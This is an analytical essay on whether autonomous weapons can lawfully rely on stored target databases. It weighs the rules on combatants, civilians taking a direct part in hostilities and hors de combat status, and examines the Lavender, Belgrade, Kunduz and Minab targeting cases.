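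The objection about bias has a firmer basis in existing law, which prohibits adverse distinction on grounds such as race, sex and religion. If young men are more likely to match a target profile, young civilian men get less protection than other civilians. Article 36 finds such differences especially hard to justify when they depend on a characteristic that a person cannot easily change. Sex is one such characteristic, unlike a badge, which a soldier can take off.

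Designers could leave age and sex out of the profile, though height, clothing and phone habits might still indirectly reveal them. A better reply is that human soldiers are also quick to suspect young men, and that a force can at least test a profile for bias before using it. This argument is good if the force runs the test and someone independent can see the results. Article 36 doubts that users could justify the differences at all, because militaries are secretive and many algorithms are opaque.

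A commander could also keep civilians out of the area where the weapon operates. Article 36 fears that anyone found inside would then have to show that they were not a target, which would undermine the presumption of civilian status. The American rule on leaving an armed group creates a similar burden, but a soldier can at least listen to an explanation.

Article 36 is least convincing when it dismisses better technology in advance as an "imaginary techno-fix". Testing can show whether software reliably recognises an enemy uniform, and the answer may change. But a sharper camera would do little to establish the status of the cook, the recruiter or the guard, which depends on who gives them orders and what they have agreed to do. Someone would have to find that out before a weapon could use it.

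## Changing status and whether databases suit combatants better than participating civilians

Additional Protocol I protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". If the mechanic guards the armed group's weapons store against the army for a single night, he loses that protection only for that shift. The treaty does not define direct participation or specify when it starts and ends. Anyone who wants to put the mechanic in a target database must first settle both points, which lawyers have debated for more than twenty years.

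### What counts as a direct part

Between 2003 and 2008 the ICRC held five meetings of 40 to 50 legal experts to clarify the rule. According to Grimal and Pollard, the experts could not reach even a majority view, so the ICRC published its interpretation in 2009 on its own authority. The interpretation binds no state, but most later argument about direct participation starts from it, even among people who reject it.

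The ICRC applies its test to a specific act, which must meet three criteria: a threshold of harm, direct causation and a "belligerent nexus", or link to the conflict.

To reach the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects from attack. It need not be violent. Clearing the enemy's mines or tapping its high command's telephones is enough. A civilian who refuses to scout for an army does not reach the threshold, because failing to help a force is different from harming it.

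Direct causation means that the act brings about the harm in one causal step. Workers in an ammunition factory add to an army's capacity to do harm, but someone else has to fire the ammunition. Assembling a roadside bomb in a workshop is also indirect, while planting it is direct. The experts were divided, however, over whether bomb-making could sometimes count as preparation for a particular attack. It doesn't matter whether the act is indispensable. Civilians who supply an army with food keep their protection, even though the army cannot fight without food. A civilian who is one of several lookouts at an ambush loses protection, even if the ambush would have worked without him. When many people carry out one operation, as in a drone strike, everyone whose act is integral to it takes a direct part.

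An act is linked to the conflict only if it is designed to cause the harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another. Looting, self-defence, and stealing army weapons to sell for private gain all lack this link.

Schmitt (2012) and Boothby both attended the meetings and consider the ICRC's test too narrow. According to Grimal and Pollard, the two argue that an act should also count if it strengthens the civilian's own side, since in war one side's gain is usually the other's loss. They would also replace the single causal step with a looser requirement that the act be integral to the conduct that leads to the harm. Schmitt's example is Iraqi insurgents who developed and produced roadside bombs and trained others to use them. Under the ICRC's rule, an instructor keeps his protection unless he is training people for a predetermined attack. The ICRC keeps its test narrow because,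 if materially helping the fighters were enough to lose protection, a large part of the population in any war would become lawful targets.

Either version would be very hard to turn into a target profile. The experts discussed a civilian woman who kept looking into a building where troops had taken cover, to show the attacking force where they were. They decided that whether this counted as direct participation depended on how important her information was to the attack. A camera would show her looking through a doorway, but not how important her information was. Location and timing are poor guides too. Bringing food to soldiers during a firefight is still indirect participation, and laying a mine is direct participation even if it explodes weeks later.

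A list of names is also a poor way to apply the ICRC's criteria, because it identifies people and the criteria apply to acts. An entry may correctly record that a man planted a bomb in March, but that alone does not permit an attack on him in June.

### Fighting for two hours a week

Under the ICRC's guidance, as Grimal and Pollard describe it, a civilian who occasionally fights regains protection each time their participation ends. Lawyers call this person a "revolving door" fighter, and the standard example is someone who farms by day and fights by night.

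If a civilian fires on an army post for two hours every Friday evening, the army may attack him for 2 of the week's 168 hours, or about 1.2 per cent of the time. If preparation and the journey home also count and bring the total to eight hours, the share rises to about 4.8 per cent. If a weapon had only his name and located him at a random moment, he would be protected from attack more than 95 times in 100, even using the eight-hour total.

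Armies choose when to strike. If intelligence officers know that a civilian takes part in attacks on Fridays, they can add the day and time to his database entry, which makes it much more useful until he changes his routine.

Soldiers at the post would find the rule hard to accept. They may know who shot at them and where he lives, and expect him back next week, but until then they have to leave him alone, or arrest him if they can. Still, if a civilian lost his protection for good after one evening's shooting, anybody who had ever carried ammunition for a neighbour would stay on the list too. An attack at home would also put the man's family at risk, which an attack at the firing position might not.

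Under the ICRC's approach, however, the man has a continuous combat function if his Friday shooting amounts to a lasting combat role in an organised armed group, and the army may then attack him on any day. If his 52 evenings a year are instead 52 separate acts, the army may attack him for only 4.8 per cent of the week. The sensor data would be identical in both cases, so for somebody like him, the recorded legal category matters more than the accuracy of everything else in the entry.

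### The Israeli judgment of 2006

In *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel*, an influential ruling on direct participation, the Supreme Court of Israel had to decide whether the government's policy of "targeted killings" was illegal. The policy was aimed at people who planned, launched or committed attacks in Israel, the West Bank and Gaza, but the strikes sometimes also harmed innocent civilians. The Court started from the premise that Israel was in an armed conflict with the organisations concerned.

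The judges neither banned the assassination policy nor approved it outright. The Public Committee, which brought the case, listed their conditions in a statement that The Electronic Intifada republished as *PCATI comments on judicial approval of assassination policy*. The army must have well-founded information and examine it in detail before an attack. It may not kill if it can use less harmful means, such as detention, interrogation and legal action. The attack must be proportionate, and there must be an in-depth, independent examination of whether the army had the right person. The committee complained that the conditions still left the security forces to decide whom to kill. The committee opposed the policy, so it had reason to call the conditions weak, but it is unlikely to have invented conditions that restrict the army.

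A list of named people could help with some of these requirements if there were a proper file on each person, but it could not show whether arrest is possible at the time of an attack. That depends on where the person is, who is with him and what troops are nearby, so somebody has to check shortly before the attack. A force that relied on a munition to find and strike him would have given up the chance to detain him before it knew whether arrest was possible.

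According to Grimal and Pollard, the Court also held that ordering others to take a direct part in hostilities is itself direct participation. Viewed from a drone, a person giving such an order might appear only to be talking on the telephone.

### Who bears the doubt

Everyone in this dispute accepts that a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt. They disagree about cases in which an army knows that a man is a civilian but cannot tell whether he is taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC would presume that he is protected. Schmitt finds no legal basis for this, because only his conduct is in doubt, not his civilian status. Boothby calls the man's participation a question of fact. Grimal and Pollard side with Schmitt and Boothby and want case-by-case assessment, although their article is mainly about whether civilian robots could take part in hostilities.

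Schmitt goes further and would treat unclear cases as participation, because this gives civilians a reason to keep away from the fighting. He relies on the Israeli judgment, but the Court had cited an earlier essay of his on the point, so the two are not independent authorities. Grimal and Pollard write that civilians have a duty to leave places where others might misread their actions. In the passage they quote from the judgment, the Court mentions only an incentive, and they admit that civilians cannot always leave.

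The ICRC's argument is much stronger for autonomous weapons. A soldier who treats participation as a question of fact can keep watching until the facts are clearer. A weapon's designers, even if they also treat participation as a question of fact, have to decide beforehand what the weapon will do if the facts never become clear. If it attacks in unclear cases, the designers have made the civilian bear the risk of a mistake. If it holds fire, they have in effect adopted the ICRC's presumption.

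Schmitt's incentive would also work badly. Civilians can see a firefight and try to get away from it, but they cannot know which gestures or journeys count as participation under a weapon's profile.

### How a list ages

Entries about membership also become false over time, though more slowly than entries about conduct. If 2 per cent of the correct entries on a list become false each day and nobody corrects them, the share still correct after *t* days is 0.98 raised to the power *t*. That is about 87 per cent after a week, 55 per cent after 30 days and 16 per cent after 90.

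The 2 per cent is an illustrative assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 0.1 per cent a day, about 97 per cent of entries would still be right after a month. An army whose soldiers serve for years might be closer to the lower rate, and a loosely organised militia in a collapsing town closer to the higher one.

Correction helps, but it has to be fairly quick. If *r* is the share of correct entries that become wrong each day, and *c* is the share of wrong entries that staff find and fix each day, the share of correct entries settles at *c* / (*r* + *c*). If *r* is 2 per cent and *c* is 10 per cent, that share is about 83 per cent. To keep the list 95 per cent correct, staff would have to fix 38 per cent of the wrong entries every day.

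These calculations fit a soldier or a full-time fighter, whose membership usually ends once, if at all, but not a civilian who fights only on Fridays. An entry marking him as a lawful target becomes correct on Friday evening and wrong again the same night, so updating the list every Monday would not help.

### Surrender, wounds and leaving the force

A soldier whose army discharges him becomes a civilian, and the enemy may not lawfully attack him for having served. The army records the discharge, but enemy intelligence may not see the record for months. From the air, a man who came home last week and still wears his army jacket will look like a soldier.

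Surrender and injury can change a person's status much faster. Umbrello and Wood's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* closely examines Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, which protects a person who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is unconscious or otherwise incapacitated by wounds or sickness. The protection applies as long as the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

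The protection also covers anyone whom the attacker "should" have recognised as hors de combat in the circumstances. A soldier with his hands up therefore does not become a lawful target just because a weapon failed to detect the gesture. The sensor's inability to recognise the gesture is a poor excuse if the force knew about that limitation when it chose the weapon.

Even people find surrender difficult to recognise, because no single method of surrendering is legally agreed. The ICRC reports that Belgium and France, among others, take a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier putting down his rifle to surrender may look much like one about to aim it. The behaviour of wounded soldiers also varies. One may lie unconscious, another may wave incoherently in pain, and another may crawl towards the enemy's lines for treatment,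 which a weapon could mistake for an advance.

Umbrello and Wood argue that a soldier's status can also depend on the attacker. They imagine a Coalition tank brigade in the 1991 Gulf War that meets an Iraqi platoon in the open desert. The Iraqis are healthy and carry rifles, but they cannot hurt a tank and have no radio to call for help. Umbrello and Wood think the tank crews could reasonably regard them as out of the fight and so must not simply shoot them. If the brigade is escorting foot soldiers, however, the Iraqis can cause casualties and are lawful targets.

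Umbrello and Wood acknowledge that this goes further than the usual reading of Article 41, under which a force may bomb a supply train far behind the front even though the soldiers aboard can do nothing about it. They say they have no direct response to this objection, but they point out that the law is not fully consistent, since it protects a soldier knocked unconscious by a wound but not one asleep in his barracks. They would also protect a train stranded behind destroyed bridges, though few commanders would agree, since armies rebuild bridges.

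The more modest part of Umbrello and Wood's argument is harder to dismiss. Only the attacking force differs between the two versions of their example, while the Iraqi platoon stays the same. If they are right, even a complete and recent database entry describing the target is not always enough to determine whether the target is hors de combat. They conclude that each type of autonomous weapon will probably need its own standard. A heavily armoured ground robot might have to spare riflemen whom a small drone flying ahead of infantry could attack.

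### The case for databases of combatants

The idea that databases suit combatants better than participating civilians seems to have no prominent advocate. There is still a strong case for it, based partly on premises that critics of autonomous weapons accept. The ICRC, for example, would limit these weapons to targets whose legal classification will probably stay the same from activation to strike.

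A soldier's membership usually passes that test. It will almost certainly outlast a loitering munition's flight, even a nine-hour one. Membership usually makes a soldier targetable for all 168 hours of a week, except any spent hors de combat, compared with two or eight hours for the man who fights on Fridays. Most soldiers also wear a uniform, and because membership alone is usually enough, the database can omit purpose and causation, which sensors are very bad at detecting.

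Combatants may lawfully be attacked, with a short list of exceptions: capture, surrender, incapacity, and medical or religious duties. A force could program a weapon to hold fire at any sign of these. Civilians are protected by default. Before lawfully attacking one, a weapon would have to establish the harm, the direct causation and the link to the conflict, and confirm that the civilian was still participating.

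This is a convincing argument about what is worth storing. A record of past participation may help analysts to show that somebody has a lasting combat role, or to predict where he will be, but it gives almost no authority to attack him. A record that somebody is a serving soldier is enough to answer the main legal question about him, and will probably still be enough a week later.

Some critics do not accept that databases suit combatants better than participating civilians. Article 36 treats direct participation and hors de combat as similarly "fluid" categories that sensors capture poorly, and the ICRC's doubts extend to attacks on people of any status. Both are right that a weapon must detect rapid changes in the status of soldiers and civilians alike. But a database is still better suited to combatants, because a soldier is usually a lawful target and a civilian usually is not.

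### Fighters without uniforms and surrender without a record

Databases clearly suit regular soldiers better than participating civilians. The same holds for members of an armed group who dress like civilians only when their enemy knows them individually. Such members may keep their role for years, so a list of names can stay accurate for a while, provided that analysts identified the right people and keep checking. A weapon that works from a profile gains little from this stability, because it has no uniform or other distinguishing sign to look for.

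Surrender is a more serious difficulty because it happens where the weapons are being used. Suppose a list of 1,000 soldiers is 99 per cent accurate, and the ten errors are soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. If all ten belong to a company of 100 that is under attack, one in ten of the soldiers the weapon can reach is legally protected from attack. After an hour of bombardment, the proportion could be far higher. An error rate averaged over a whole army would greatly understate the danger to these soldiers.

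Holding fire at any sign of surrender or injury would help, but soldiers under fire also lie down and keep still, so a weapon that spared every motionless person would rarely attack infantry. Ignoring stillness would mean killing the wounded. The ICRC warns that using weapons unable to recognise surrender or incapacity may, depending on the circumstances, break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It considers the risk greatest when weapons are used in swarms or otherwise on a large scale, because repeated strikes could be expected to hit people who have already surrendered or been incapacitated.

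### Updates that follow conduct

A real-time update could in principle correct all this. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers describe legal tests that continue after a commander chooses a target. The weapon, or the people working with it, repeat the tests in more detail until it is too late to recall the attack. They cancel the attack if an earlier assumption, such as the classification of the target, no longer holds.

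The design is deliberately optimistic, and its makers do not claim to know how to build every part. They write three legal rules as formulas: choosing the least dangerous of several similar targets, minimising civilian harm, and keeping that harm proportionate. None of the formulas determines whether a person is a lawful target. Kwik and colleagues concede that telling combatants from civilians may remain very difficult, while telling military aircraft from civilian ones should be feasible soon. If the first classification is unreliable, repeating it more often may not make it right.

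For surrender, the update also has to be very quick. A soldier who raises his hands to a loitering munition has nobody to surrender to unless someone is watching its camera feed. If the munition hits 15 seconds after starting its dive, the observer has to notice the gesture, interpret it and send an abort order within that time, over a link that the enemy may be jamming.

Updates might help more with some participating civilians. If a drone films a man carrying a mortar to a field and firing at an army post, his name and past conduct are unnecessary, because firing the mortar plainly meets the criteria for harm and causation, and usually for the link to the conflict as well. If the drone keeps him in view and the strike comes while he is firing, the evidence for attacking him may be stronger than the evidence against a man in a uniform jacket whom a weapon's sensors detect for two seconds.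 The advantage of databases for targeting combatants therefore applies mainly to stored data, and good live observation could reverse it in particular cases.

Such cases are probably a small part of civilian participation. The woman at the doorway, the lookout and the person giving orders by telephone do nothing that a camera alone could classify. Even in the mortar case, somebody has to know when the man stopped participating. If he drops the tube and runs into a market, a weapon that kept tracking him would follow the right person, but he might have regained his protection by then, and an attack there could kill others.

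The table sets out what each status depends on and how an attacker might keep track of it. The speeds are rough judgments.

| Status | What makes it true | How fast it changes | What a sensor can observe | What an update would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant | Membership of a state's armed forces, outside medical and religious roles | Usually over months or years | Uniform, insignia, equipment | Intelligence about discharges and changes of role |
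| Member of an organised armed group | On the ICRC's test, a lasting combat role | Over weeks or years, often with no visible sign | Weapons and presence at attacks, but rarely the role | Fresh evidence of the role, or of having left it |
| Civilian taking a direct part | A specific act that meets all three criteria | Within minutes or hours, sometimes repeatedly | Some acts, such as firing a mortar, but seldom their purpose | Unbroken observation from the act to the strike, and a judgment about purpose |
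| Hors de combat through surrender | A clearly expressed intention to surrender, with no hostile act or attempt to escape | Within seconds | Raised hands, a white flag or a dropped rifle, all open to misreading | Someone watching, and a link fast enough to stop the attack |
| Hors de combat through wounds or sickness | Incapacity, with no hostile act or attempt to escape | Within seconds for a wound | Stillness, posture or erratic movement | The same link, and enough time to tell injury from taking cover |
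| Hors de combat through capture | Being in the enemy's power, with no hostile act or attempt to escape | Within minutes | Guards or restraints, if they are in view | A prompt report from the troops holding the prisoner |
| Former soldier | Discharge from the armed forces | Usually once | Very little, and old uniform may mislead | Personnel records or other intelligence |

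## Reported cases of target lists and outdated records

Four reported wartime cases involve stored target data. In Gaza, software reportedly compiled lists of people and buildings to attack. In Belgrade in 1999 and Minab in 2026, American planners relied on records that were years out of date. In Kunduz in 2015, the record was correct but the aircrew did not have it. People made the final decision to attack in all four cases, and no autonomous weapon is known to have selected a target in any of them.

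### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to flag suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets for assassination, and at one point the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names. The dataset behind Lavender included some civil defence workers. If the army labelled these workers as militants, the software would have learned to give high scores to people like them.

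Abraham's sources said that officers had blanket approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to examine the raw intelligence. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was a man. The sources said that the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases and occasionally flagged people with only a loose connection to an armed group.

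One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If 10 per cent of the entries were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who should not have been on it. Nobody has reported how many people on the list the army attacked, so this figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths. The error rate reportedly came from checking a sample, and it would apply only to the cut-off score in use at the time. A lower cut-off would add names, and a higher share of those would probably be mistakes.

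Checking that the target is a man could catch very few of these errors. It would rule out a woman the software had flagged by mistake, but not a male rescue worker, a fighter's brother or a man who had left the group. An officer would have had to look at the evidence behind the score to catch those errors.

All these figures come from the same six unnamed intelligence officers, whose testimony +972 shared with *The Guardian*. Fortune could not verify their account, and the dozen newspapers that repeated it add little corroboration. The officers are still fairly credible on the quality of the review, since those who say they were a rubber stamp are describing their own poor work. The error rate they report is less reliable because the published accounts do not explain how the army drew its sample or what it counted as a mistake. Listing a Hamas cook, for example, might be a mistake only under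 some definitions of membership.

The Israeli military disputes the account. According to a column in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2024), it maintains that the computer's output is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions. In a statement to *The Guardian*, the military went further and said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether somebody is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom forces may attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

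The military's statement and the officers' testimony conflict over what the software does. Their accounts of human review could both be true, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. A log of how long each reviewer kept each file open would do much to settle the matter, but outsiders have no such log.

Michael Schmitt analysed both of Israel's systems in a 2024 essay, *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict*. He does not regard such software as unlawful in itself. In his view, the legality of an attack depends on how people use the output, including whether they take the feasible steps to verify the target.

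On that approach, 20 seconds might be enough for a commander approving a file on which an analyst had spent a day. The officers' account is damaging because the 20 seconds were often most of the human review. A 10 per cent error rate might satisfy a state like Norway, which requires only that a target be more likely than not to be lawful. But the duty to do everything feasible also requires a better check if one was practical.

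One of the officers defended the practice by saying that in wartime there is no time to investigate every junior militant. This would be persuasive for a man about to fire a rocket, but it is much less so for a low-ranking member at home, who will probably still be there the next day. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 names in 37 days. It is hard to call such checks impossible, though they would have slowed the bombing a great deal.

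The army reportedly also had a tool called "Where's Daddy?" According to The Conversation, it monitored the people Lavender had identified and alerted the military when they went home, often to their families. The tool updated a target's location in real time, but it could not correct a mistake about who the man was or whether he still belonged to the group. If he had been listed by mistake, more accurate tracking would have made his death more likely.

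Habsora, known in English as the Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. A +972 report cited by The Conversation said it generates targets "almost automatically". Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that its target division produced 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, up from about 50 per year. According to NPR, only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war came from the Gospel. That is about 18 a day over the 11-day war. Kohavi may have been counting all the division's targets, including those the army never attacked. Neither figure shows how many of the targets were correct.

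A review by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group sympathetic to the Israeli military, found that analysts had discarded the intelligence on places they examined and rejected as targets, so the system had no data on what wasn't a target. Software trained that way may learn that rockets are often stored in basements without learning how many basements contain none. The institute hoped that the army had since fixed this.

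### Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms-procurement office a few hundred metres away. Most public information about the mistake comes from the American government, chiefly from CIA director George Tenet's testimony to a congressional committee that July.

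Tenet described two failures. The CIA had a street address for the procurement office but no coordinates, so an officer estimated its position from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets and mistakenly picked the embassy's location. Staff then checked that location against databases of places that forces should not attack. The embassy had moved there from another part of the city in 1996, but the databases still listed its old address, so the check found no problem.

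The outdated record therefore made the safeguard that should have caught the original mistake fail, but it did not cause that mistake. A current entry would have shown a protected building where the bombs were to fall. Several reviewers looked at the target, but they relied on the same databases, so another reviewer with the same data would not have helped.

Some American officials knew where the new embassy was, but the targeting staff did not consult them. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the procurement office and telephoned colleagues to say so, but the attack went ahead, and the bombs worked properly.

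China has never accepted this explanation. Later in 1999, *The Observer* reported that NATO had bombed the embassy deliberately, which American and British officials denied. Tenet was an interested party, but his account is unflattering, and in 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined several others over the bombing.

### Kunduz, 2015

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a trauma hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz, killing 42 people. MSF, the medical charity also called Doctors Without Borders, ran the hospital and had given its coordinates to American forces days earlier. The hospital was on their no-strike list.

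US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, published a redacted investigation in April 2016. It found that the crew had taken off early to answer an emergency, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. A communications failure in flight then prevented headquarters from sending them data, so the crew did not have the list's entry, which was accurate and up to date.

Afghan forces wanted the crew to attack a compound that the Taliban had seized, about 400 metres from the hospital. The gunship had moved away from the city because of a suspected missile threat, and from there the coordinates pointed its sensors at an empty field. The crew then looked for a building that fitted the description they had been given over the radio, and settled on the hospital. In effect, their target profile was a few spoken words about a large building, which matched more than one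 building.

People had at least two chances to stop the attack. Shortly before firing, the crew sent headquarters the coordinates of the building they were targeting. Headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed in time that the building was on it. MSF also telephoned, 12 minutes into the attack according to General John Campbell, then the American commander in Afghanistan. He said headquarters took another 17 minutes to realize the mistake, by which time the gunship had stopped firing.

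Software is very good at comparing a pair of coordinates with a list. A simple program on the aircraft that blocked fire near any listed site might have saved the hospital, if the crew had loaded the list. This is an argument for automating a restraint, which is different from automating the choice of target.

Central Command disciplined 16 people but concluded that the attack was not a war crime, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. MSF did not get the independent inquiry it wanted, so here too the fullest account comes from the military that carried out the attack.

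### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most counts put the number of dead above 150, including about 120 children. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that the Pentagon had still not published its investigation in mid-October, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. In June, President Trump said he did not think the United States was to blame.

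There is nevertheless good evidence that an old record played a part. Two sources told Reuters (2026) in March that the strike may have resulted from outdated targeting data. On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. Two people broadly confirmed this to the *Washington Post*, whose article also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These sources are anonymous and may all have been describing the same inquiry. The satellite images of the school are independent of them, and so is the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, which published its findings in September.

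According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school building a military target because the site was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base, painted in bright colours and given playgrounds, but the stored classification did not change.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who said that an American analyst entered a remark about the site in a digital tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to MIDB, the official database that American forces use to develop targets, and nobody passed the remark to commanders. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years without correcting the database.

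The dates suggest that newer photographs alone would not have been enough. Targeting staff reportedly used seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019, but Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that the fence and a separate entrance were already visible in images from 2016. If both dates are right, the old imagery already showed the change, and somebody still had to compare it with earlier pictures and question the label. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes a similar point. Without such a comparison, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

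#### Warnings and reviews

CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development software showed alerts for records that needed rechecking, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of its sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had started with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed ones until later.

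That order makes sense if the worry is that a missile will hit an empty field, since a launcher may move overnight and a building will not. But a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same, so the record of a fixed site can become dangerously wrong even if a missile hits the recorded location. The missile in Minab seems to have gone where its planners sent it. The UN mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to its report as quoted in The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), and that the damage did not come from an attack on the neighbouring compound.

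American doctrine makes commanders responsible for deciding whether to strike a target. They can also use an optional additional review, called target vetting, in which officials check the accuracy of the intelligence and look at any new imagery. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this review on the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Bloomberg also reported that Central Command vetted targets before the war. If it vetted this one, officials either missed the school or relied on the same outdated record.

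Some of the causes are much older than the war. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes by hand. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, criticised MIDB's "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020, and its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update the critical target information there, which is probably longer than an air force would have if it went to war at short notice.

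Accounts of the role of artificial intelligence conflict. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Later, The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators had found over-reliance on AI among the contributing factors, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. American forces plan strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. That speed could have left less time to notice the alerts, even if the software did not select the school as a target. The Pentagon has not yet published its report, so any firmer conclusion would be premature.

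#### Negligence or recklessness

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission went further, concluding that the United States acted recklessly, "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*. The mission's findings are not binding, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than a criminal court would require.

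If CNN's sources are right, the ignored alerts support the charge of recklessness better than the old record does, because a commander who proceeds despite a warning has accepted some risk, while one who doesn't know a record is out of date may be careless. However, a general warning that a file is old is different from a warning that the building is now a school. The 2019 remark would have been much stronger evidence of what commanders knew if it had reached them, but apparently it never did.

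Ynetnews also reports that the mission found the United States had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The American reporting describes a mislabelled building instead. The two could be connected, because a report of a commander's visit would be easier to believe if the database listed the site as a naval facility. But if the commander was the main reason for the strike, correcting the label might not have prevented it.

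### How far the cases apply to autonomous weapons

Each of these attacks relied on data that planners could also have loaded into a weapon that selects its own targets. The table shows how far a correction got in each case, and what such a weapon would probably have done if it had used the same data without a further human check.

| Case | Stored data | Where the correction stopped | A weapon acting alone on the same data |
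|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, as its critics describe it | Names of suspected members, chosen by score | Reviewers did not have to examine the evidence behind a score | Would attack the people on the list, including any women whom reviewers had removed |
| Belgrade | Wrong coordinates, and the embassy's old address on the no-strike list | The databases did not record the move, and an officer's doubts did not reach a decision-maker | Would hit the embassy |
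| Kunduz | A correct no-strike entry | The entry was at headquarters and not on the aircraft | Would hold fire if it carried the list; otherwise the result would depend on its profile |
| Minab | A military label for a building that had become a school | The analyst's remark stayed in a separate tool, and commanders set aside alerts | Would hit the school |

The bombs in Belgrade and the missile in Midnab needed no ability to select targets, so neither case depended on autonomy. An autonomous weapon would have received the same bad record. The cases are good evidence that a large, experienced military can keep a false entry for years, even after one of its own staff has noticed the change. The library for an autonomous weapon would not obviously be better maintained, unless it were much smaller. A list of radar signatures may well be smaller, since it describes types of equipment rather than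 every building in a country.

These cases are poor evidence of how often such failures happen. Outsiders investigated the attacks because they went badly wrong, and mostly because they killed people whose deaths governments could not ignore. In Minab, commanders reportedly approved other targets despite the same alerts, and nobody has published how many of those records were accurate. Without that number, nobody can calculate an error rate for American target data, let alone for autonomous weapons, which were not used in these attacks.

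The cases also do not settle whether a human check is worth having. Critics of autonomous weapons can point out that people noticed the problem in Belgrade and Minab, years or days before the bombs fell, and that no sensor on a bomb would have recognised an embassy. Defenders can answer that people still approved every one of these attacks. That reply is weaker than it looks, because in Belgrade and Minab the doubts of one person did not reach the person with the authority, and removing the second person would not have fixed that.

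A machine could do better in one respect, because a force could program it to refuse any target whose record nobody had checked for, say, six months. That rule would have stopped the strike on the school if it had been left on. But commanders in a hurry reportedly set aside the alerts in February, and others under similar pressure could raise the limit from six months to ten years.

Some autonomous weapons are less exposed to this kind of mistake than a missile with fixed coordinates. A Harpy sent to Minab would have searched for radar signals, which a school does not emit. Its crew would still have had to judge in advance whether civilians were near any radar it might find. American planners would base that judgment on records of populated places and protected sites, and MIDB is the national database for no-strike lists as well as target lists. On a map drawn from its entry for Minab, the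 school was part of the base.

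## Experiments on target matching and human review

Experiments can provide error rates that wartime cases cannot, because researchers know the correct answer in each trial. Engineers have tested how well software recognises vehicles and people when conditions differ from those in its stored data. Other researchers have tested whether people notice when a machine's identification is wrong.

### Vehicles in radar images

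For more than 25 years, the main public test of vehicle recognition by radar has been MSTAR, a set of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of ten military vehicles. SAR works at night and in any weather. Modern software identifies the right vehicle about 99 per cent of the time. To find out how much of that score depends on the vehicle, Shaya (2026) trained and tested a network on images with the vehicle blacked out (*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*).

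When only a thin frame of ground remained in the image, the network still named the right vehicle in 73.3 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The network can learn to recognise the ground a tank was standing on as well as the tank itself, and a high score does not show which it used. Other researchers had reported the same weakness as early as 2004.

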